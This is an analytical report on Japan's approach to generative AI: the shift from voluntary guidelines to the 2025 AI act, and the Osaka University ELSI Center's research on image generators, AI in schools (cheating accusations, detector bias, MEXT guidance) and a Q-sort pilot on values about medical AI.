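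There were several reasons for this order. The Council thought generative AI was so new that experts and officials knew no more about it than anyone else, and that a detailed statute might regulate the wrong thing. Companies needed predictable rules, but the rules also had to change with the technology. The Council also thought technology might solve some of the problems it caused, as spam filters had for email, and hoped for software that would detect fakes or remove harmful output.

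The Council also read the foreign evidence differently from Sanbe. It reported that opinion was divided within both Europe and America, where some people also wanted to use existing law where possible and avoid excessive regulation. For example, Italy's privacy regulator had suspended ChatGPT, but the country's deputy prime minister had called the order excessive. The EU's member states had amended the AI bill to favor innovation, while a committee of the European Parliament had voted to tighten it.

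The two sides are closer than their labels suggest, since Sanbe agreed that existing law already applied to AI, wanted that law reviewed sector by sector, and accepted that some regulation only gets in the way. They disagree mainly about when to legislate. The Council would wait until existing law had proved inadequate, which leaves the people harmed in the meantime to test it in court. Sanbe would legislate on responsibility beforehand, which risks producing bad rules.

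The best argument against relying on voluntary measures is in the Council's own paper. When discussing privacy, the Council asked developers to disclose how they handle data, but conceded that it might be difficult in practice to check whether they strictly followed the rules. Sanbe's proposals would not remove that difficulty, but a regulator with legal powers can at least demand records.

### From guidelines to a statute

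After the Hiroshima summit, Japan sent the other G7 members a questionnaire in June 2023, according to JIPDEC. Every respondent named disinformation and the manipulation of opinion as a risk of generative AI, and most named privacy and intellectual property. On 7 September the G7's digital ministers agreed on the need for international principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The leaders endorsed the principles and the code, which is voluntary, on 30 October.

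The Japanese government had several overlapping sets of AI guidelines. The communications ministry's 2019 guidelines were for companies that provide or use AI services, and the economy ministry's 2021 guidelines were for those that develop and operate AI systems. The Council began working on a replacement, and a September 2023 outline divided the audience into five groups, from the people who write algorithms to those who use AI at work. The two ministries published the final *AI Guidelines for Business* in April 2024. These guidelines carry no penalties and reduce the five groups to developers, providers and business users.

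That September, Sanbe made the point again in an interview published in the Nikkei newspaper, under a headline saying that Europe and America were ahead on AI regulation and Japan urgently needed to respond.

Japan's parliament passed an AI act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. Most of its duties fall on the government. The act created an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and required a national plan. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and can give companies guidance and advice. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy, but the act contains no fines and no list of banned or high-risk systems. The cabinet adopted the first basic plan that December. The plan covers using AI, building it in Japan, making it trustworthy and adapting society to it.

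Japan therefore has an AI law, but it differs from the kind Sanbe described in 2023. Unlike guidelines alone, the act gives the government a legal basis for asking what happened when a self-driving car hits a cyclist, but it does not settle who pays.

Policy in late 2026 still relies on voluntary measures. When Google declined most of the August code on AI and intellectual property, for example, the government could not compel it to comply. The Council had foreseen problems with checking compliance, but a company can openly refuse to follow this code without breaching it.

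### Who read and used the surveys

The March overview was viewed far more often than the policy survey. The library's record shows almost 14,000 file views for the overview, while the survey had 3,759 by 19 February 2026. These counts don't show how many people read each paper, and they exclude views of the overview on the center's own website. The overview also came out five months earlier, when ChatGPT was new, and publicity may explain part of the gap too. The center announced the overview in a press release on 18 April 2023, but its list of press releases for that year has none for the policy survey.

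The Asahi newspaper covered the overview five days after the press release, under a headline presenting ChatGPT's rapid spread as practice for dealing with new technology. The center also lists articles in Nikkei in June and Yomiuri in November. Their headlines are about research on the ethics and social effects of advanced technology in general, so they are better evidence of interest in the field than in either survey.

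Hara's *Using Generative AI as Part of DX, and ELSI* makes the most detailed use of the overview outside the university. It is a set of webinar slides from the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, a think tank ("DX" is short for digital transformation). Hara starts from the overview and a newspaper article on learning English, and reproduces the overview's structure, its three opening questions and its lists of issues. Katirai and colleagues recommended no rules, but Hara says some problems specific to image generators urgently need changes in the law. At the end, Hara adds the question of whether people learn enough philosophy, literature and aesthetics to recognize what a machine is drawing on.

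Companies may also have used the surveys, but the evidence is indirect. Mitsubishi Electric was studying the risks of generative AI with the center when one of its AI strategists spoke about managing those risks at the center's January 2025 forum. The annual report does not connect that work to either survey.

There is even less evidence of use by the government. The Council's paper, finished six weeks after the overview came out, does not cite it, but the paper's few footnotes only define terms and point to government documents, so the lack of a citation means little. The center's annual reports for 2023 and 2024 do not mention any member sitting on a national AI policy panel, but they do not list everything members do elsewhere. They do mention that Kishimoto joined an expert committee for a Sports Agency project on physical conditioning. In October 2024 Yuko Harayama, who heads the Tokyo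 support center of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, visited the ELSI Center with a group to discuss how the two centers might work together. The annual report records no resulting joint project.

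## Later studies: image generators, schools and health care

After the two broad surveys of 2023, center researchers turned to narrower subjects, beginning with image generators. *Situating the social issues of image generation models* (Katirai, Garcia and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers had examined these systems far less closely than language models, although the risks are comparable. The paper appeared as a preprint in November 2023 and in the journal *AI and Ethics* in July 2024. Noa Garcia and Yuta Nakashima of the university's Institute for Datability Science joined the three researchers who had written the surveys, adding expertise in machine learning.

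### Image generators, stage by stage

The team started from core papers, followed the references to related work, ran some extra searches, and stopped when further reading seemed to add nothing new. They favored the latest work because the field was changing quickly. This was not a systematic review, in which researchers fix their search terms in advance and screen everything they find. It is a sensible way to learn what people are worried about, but another team could not easily repeat the search, and the number of papers on an issue doesn't show how serious it is.

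They grouped the issues into seven clusters, six of which match headings in the March overview. The seventh, culture, replaces "advanced AI". It keeps the overview's question about displaced artists and adds others, such as how inaccurate pictures of historical events might change people's understanding of the past.

The paper's main addition is the model life cycle, the stages an AI model goes through from data collection to use:

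1. In data acquisition, developers collect images with text that describes them, then filter out unsuitable pairs.
2. In model design, they choose a type of model, train it and may refine it with people's ratings.
3. In deployment, users type prompts, either on a company's server or on their own computers, and get images back.
4. In the final stage, people use and publish the images, some of which may end up in the training data for the next model.

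Much of the text in the first stage comes from descriptions that websites attach to pictures. The art site ArtStation, for example, encouraged artists to describe their work in detail to help disabled people. Those descriptions also made the pictures convenient training material for systems that now compete with the artists.

| Issue | At data acquisition | At later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collections too large to document | Offensive output; poor working conditions for people who refine models |
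| Intellectual property | Copyrighted works | Disputes over prompts; output too close to existing works |
| Bias | Stereotypes in web images | Raters' prejudices; altered prompts; stereotyped output |
| Privacy | Faces and medical scans | Explicit pictures of real people; prompts that platforms might keep |
| Information | Captions that nobody has checked | Realistic fakes with no mark of their origin |
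| Culture | Culturally important images, taken by scraping | False pictures of history; lost work for artists |
| Natural environment | Energy and hardware | Energy and hardware |

Bias is an example of a problem that moves through these stages. It enters with the data, and filtering can make it worse. Nichol and colleagues, whose work the paper cites, suspected that the training data for OpenAI's DALL-E 2 showed women too often in sexualized contexts. When they filtered out that content, the model produced too few women for neutral prompts. During refinement, the people who rate images may add their own prejudices. At deployment, a prompt such as "a doctor at home" doesn't specify the doctor's sex, skin color or kind of house, so the model fills in these details. To make its pictures more varied, DALL-E 2 altered some prompts without telling users. Users who see a stereotyped image often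 take it for a one-off mistake. Some of these images then go into stock photo collections or police sketches of suspects, and any that people publish may be used to train the next model.

The most useful lesson here is that fixing a problem at one stage can cause another elsewhere. Katirai, Garcia and colleagues give another example, "machine unlearning", which makes a trained model forget particular material. It can help with copyright and privacy but may worsen the representation of minorities. The scheme is less helpful for deciding where to act first, because nearly every issue arises at several stages. The team offers risk assessors a grid of stages and issues but leaves it blank. Even rough scores for severity and likelihood, like those the center gave its campus gates, would have made the grid more practical.

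The comparison with language models also relies on argument rather than measurement. The team's best points are that people believe pictures more readily than text, that faces are inherently sensitive, and that a picture can carry stereotypes in its background. They also cited the number of lawsuits over image generators as a sign that copyright problems were worse there, but this point was soon out of date because The New York Times sued OpenAI over its language models before the journal version appeared. They make an exception for the natural environment, which they suspect language models harm more because those models train on more data. But they also cite evidence that generating images is among the most energy-intensive uses of AI, so heavy use of image generators could change that.

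Unlike the March overview, this paper calls for regulation. Katirai, Garcia and colleagues think there are limits to relying on researchers to develop technology ethically, and they want rules that cover all seven clusters. They also want developers to test models for bias and environmental impact as well as image quality, and to release datasets and models so that outsiders can audit them. However, open release makes misuse harder to stop, as with Stable Diffusion. The center's *Annual Report 2024* lists one follow-up, a joint poster the team presented at a Spanish embassy event in November 2024.

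### Pupils as users of AI

Center researchers were already studying EdTech (digital tools for teaching, learning and school administration) before ChatGPT appeared. Wakabayashi and Kishimoto took part in a project that produced *EdTech ELSI101* (2022), a booklet from Kei Kano's laboratory at Shiga University. Its examples include software that measures pupils' proficiency for use in entrance examinations, and face and voice recognition that takes attendance or measures emotion and concentration. In 2023 the two researchers published a first casebook, ELSI NOTE No. 31, on problems with such systems, mostly abroad. They found that schools had monitored attention through brain waves and predicted dropouts from pupils' movements and friendships, and that pupils' data had been used for purposes such as advertising and military recruitment.

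These systems, such as attendance cameras, analyze pupils, who can do very little with them. Kishimoto (2025), in *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, argues that generative AI turns pupils into active users, which expands both the benefits and the risks. A pupil can get help with algebra from a chatbot late at night, but can also hand in an essay that the chatbot wrote, believe a false answer or type in private family information.

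Like the image-generator paper, Kishimoto follows the problems from the collection of training data to the output. Kishimoto proposes that schools and governments use procurement guidelines and pledges to influence AI companies, that institutions write their own policies, and that teachers and students get training. Procurement seems the most promising because a company that wants to sell to schools has a reason to accept their conditions, but it would not cover a free chatbot that a child uses at home. In a July 2025 survey by the internet company LINE Yahoo, just under 60% of Japanese teenagers used generative AI, more than any other age group, and mainly for studying.

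The contrast between the two kinds of AI is also imperfect, because generative AI has made pupils into users while giving schools new reasons and new tools to analyze them. Teachers who worry that pupils are using chatbots now run pupils' essays through detection software, and some use language models to grade them.

### The 2025 casebook

The evidence for this is in a second casebook, ELSI NOTE No. 57, published four months before Kishimoto's paper. Wakabayashi and Kishimoto (2025), in *Collection of national and international cases to examine ELSI*, gathered cases up to July 2025 of generative AI raising ethical, legal or social problems in education, along with the main guidelines. They sorted the cases into three groups: use by pupils and students, use by teachers, and the development of EdTech products. They don't explain how they searched or why they left cases out. Most of the cases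 come from American and British news stories, research papers and surveys by advocacy groups, so the casebook shows which problems can occur but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

Accusations of cheating take up the most space. In April 2023 the plagiarism checker Turnitin wrongly flagged a University of California student's essay as AI-written. The case had already gone to the university's disciplinary office when the student learned of the teacher's suspicion. The file's editing history proved the student innocent, but the investigation stayed on record, and the student had to report it when applying to law schools. Preparing a defense also took time away from coursework, and the student's grades began to fall.

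A Massachusetts high school punished a student for using AI in a history assignment in December 2023. The parents sued, arguing that the student handbook did not prohibit AI. The school replied that the handbook prohibited unauthorized technology and passing off existing work as one's own, and a federal court sided with the school in November 2024. Only a clearer rule would have helped in this case, whereas better detection software might have spared the student in California.

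Non-native English speakers may also be falsely accused more often. Wakabayashi and Kishimoto cite a study by Liang and colleagues in which detectors flagged 61% of essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, compared with 5% of those by native speakers. Jiang and colleagues later developed a method that did not show this bias, though a new language model could change the result.

The evidence on grading is less consistent. One study found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave Asian American students lower scores than human graders did. Another found that the model gave Black students' essays lower scores, but human graders' scores showed a similar gap in the same data. The second result suggests that replacing the software with a teacher would not necessarily make grading fairer.

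The main case in the third group is "Ed", a chatbot that the American company AllHere built for schools in Los Angeles. It used attendance and grade records to answer parents' questions, such as how a child was doing in math. A former engineer at the company told the school district and other authorities that Ed's prompts contained pupils' personal data, including data irrelevant to the question, and that parents had no say in how the system shared it. The engineer believed this broke the district's security policy. The evidence comes mainly from one dismissed employee, but a school could check for the same risk before buying a similar product.

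Wakabayashi and Kishimoto conclude that nobody can stop generative AI from entering schools, and that people should instead decide which parts of teaching it could replace but should not. The advice is good, but the claim that nobody can stop it is too sweeping. Their own casebook reports that the Australian state of Victoria banned state schools in 2024 from using generative AI to write school reports and newsletters. A government can ban chatbots for particular school tasks, even if it may not be able to stop children from using them at home.

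### The education ministry's guidance

Japan's education ministry (MEXT) published provisional advice on generative AI in schools in July 2023 and revised it in December 2024. Version 2.0 of MEXT's *Guideline for the Use of Generative AI in Elementary and Secondary Education* (2024) neither bans nor requires its use. MEXT advises that pupils should use it only where it helps them develop the abilities the national curriculum calls for. Users should treat its output as a reference, make the final judgment themselves and take responsibility for the result. MEXT also warns that pupils may use AI unintentionally, because search engines now include it.

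The casebook gives an example from a private junior high school in Tokyo. More than half of 250 first-year pupils gave almost the same wrong answer to a science question because they had copied it from an AI answer in a search engine. A school rule about chatbots might not have covered copying from search results.

The guideline, like the casebook, covers privacy, bias and support for teachers, and Wakabayashi and Kishimoto include it among the main responses to the problems they describe. But it places lighter demands on companies than Kishimoto does. Under Version 2.0, AI providers are expected to act responsibly, offer training and listen to schools, whereas procurement rules would let a school refuse to buy.

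On 30 June 2026 MEXT officials proposed updating the guideline to version 2.1 without waiting for the next national curriculum. They admitted that the existing text was too focused on general principles, and that schools were avoiding useful applications because the rules were unclear. The six proposed items cover AI agents, duties for providers, the setting and assessment of assignments, and concrete examples of when pupils should and should not use AI. They do not mention detection software, although assessment is close to the casebook's main concern.

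The officials also wanted to deal with pupils who skip the work of learning, and cited an experiment that the casebook had reported a year earlier. Bastani and colleagues divided about 1,000 Turkish high school students into three groups for math practice. One used notes and textbooks, another an ordinary chatbot, and the third a chatbot designed to give hints. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. In an exam without AI, however, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% below the textbook group, while the tutoring group did no better than the textbook group. The hints therefore prevented the harm but produced no lasting gain, which practice scores alone would not have shown.

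Meanwhile, the share of schools where no staff used generative AI for school administration fell from 76.7% in fiscal 2023 to 16.3% in fiscal 2025, according to the same officials. The trade site Media Innovation reported in August 2026 that a draft for the next curriculum mentions the use of AI for the first time. Changes are due to reach elementary schools in fiscal 2030.

Some schools are moving sooner. MEXT's *Visit to Toda Daini Elementary School* (2026) reports that the city of Toda, near Tokyo, adopted new rules in October 2026 and has begun lessons in which elementary pupils talk directly with generative AI. The education minister saw sixth graders, who are 11 or 12 in Japan, revise scripts for talks about books, using AI output as a reference but choosing their own words. The minister hoped that Toda would become a national model. The casebook notes that UNESCO, the UN's education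 agency, called in 2023 for a minimum age of 13 for AI tools in classrooms.

### Sorting cards about medical AI

In its health care research, the center studies what people value rather than what has gone wrong. In *Design of a Q-sort Method for Evaluating People's Values* (ELSI NOTE No. 67), Yamamoto, Kogetsu and colleagues (2026) distinguish values, which are priorities that shape many of a person's judgments, from opinions about particular systems, which may change with the news. Surveys often miss values because people can call everything important or give the answer that sounds best, whereas a Q-sort makes them choose which things matter more.

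Yamamoto and colleagues began with about 200 candidate statements from earlier research. One source was *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2023 study by Katirai, Yamamoto and colleagues that drew on a panel of patients and members of the public. They cut the statements to 39 and put each on a card. A participant first sorts the cards into piles of high, medium and low importance, then places them in a grid with columns from +4 (most important) to −4 (least important). Each column has a fixed number of places, with the most in the middle, so moving a card to a higher column means moving another to a lower one.

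Researchers then compare the participants' grids. Everyone uses the same set of scores, which average zero, so the correlation between two people simplifies to r = Σxy / Σx², where x and y are the two people's scores for each card. A result of 1 means identical grids, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite grids. Researchers then use factor analysis, a statistical method for finding patterns in such correlations, to identify groups of people who sorted the cards in similar ways. In ordinary surveys, they more often use it to group questions.

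The note contains results, but only from a small pilot in December 2023. Yamamoto and colleagues asked 30 members of the public and 37 medical staff to take part, and got usable answers from 23 and 3. They found three types:

- Cautious people want controls, maintenance and staff training in place before hospitals introduce AI.
- A second type hopes for better diagnosis and relief from staff shortages but wants a balance with conventional medicine.
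- Realists think that people who want medical AI should be able to use it, and that hospitals should start where they can.

All three medical staff were realists, but they are too few to generalize from to doctors and nurses, especially since the team recruited them from people connected with the project. The types also fit some members of the public poorly. Three matched their closest type negatively, meaning they tended to rank its cards in reverse, and another matched none of the types well. Yamamoto and colleagues describe the work as an early design and report no larger study.

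The note discusses medical AI in general and does not single out generative AI when describing its method and results. The pilot took more than two years to appear, so it was not one of the center's quick responses. The pilot's most practical product may be a free set of printable cards with explanations on the back. About ten people are enough for a Q-sort, so a hospital could use the cards to learn where its staff and patients disagree before buying a system.

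### AI agents and the most capable models

By March 2026 the center had published little on AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision, or on the most capable models. The center's news list has ten notes from August 2025 to February 2026, and none of their titles mentions either subject. Several are about AI in specific settings, such as university admissions and the assessment of child abuse, and others cover Expo 2025 in Osaka, social media and research policy. The only two from 2026 are the Q-sort note and a legal study of compensation for dismissed workers.

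The life cycle in the image-generator paper would need changes to cover agents. In its last stage, a person receives a picture and decides what to do with it, but an agent may act before anyone has looked at its output.
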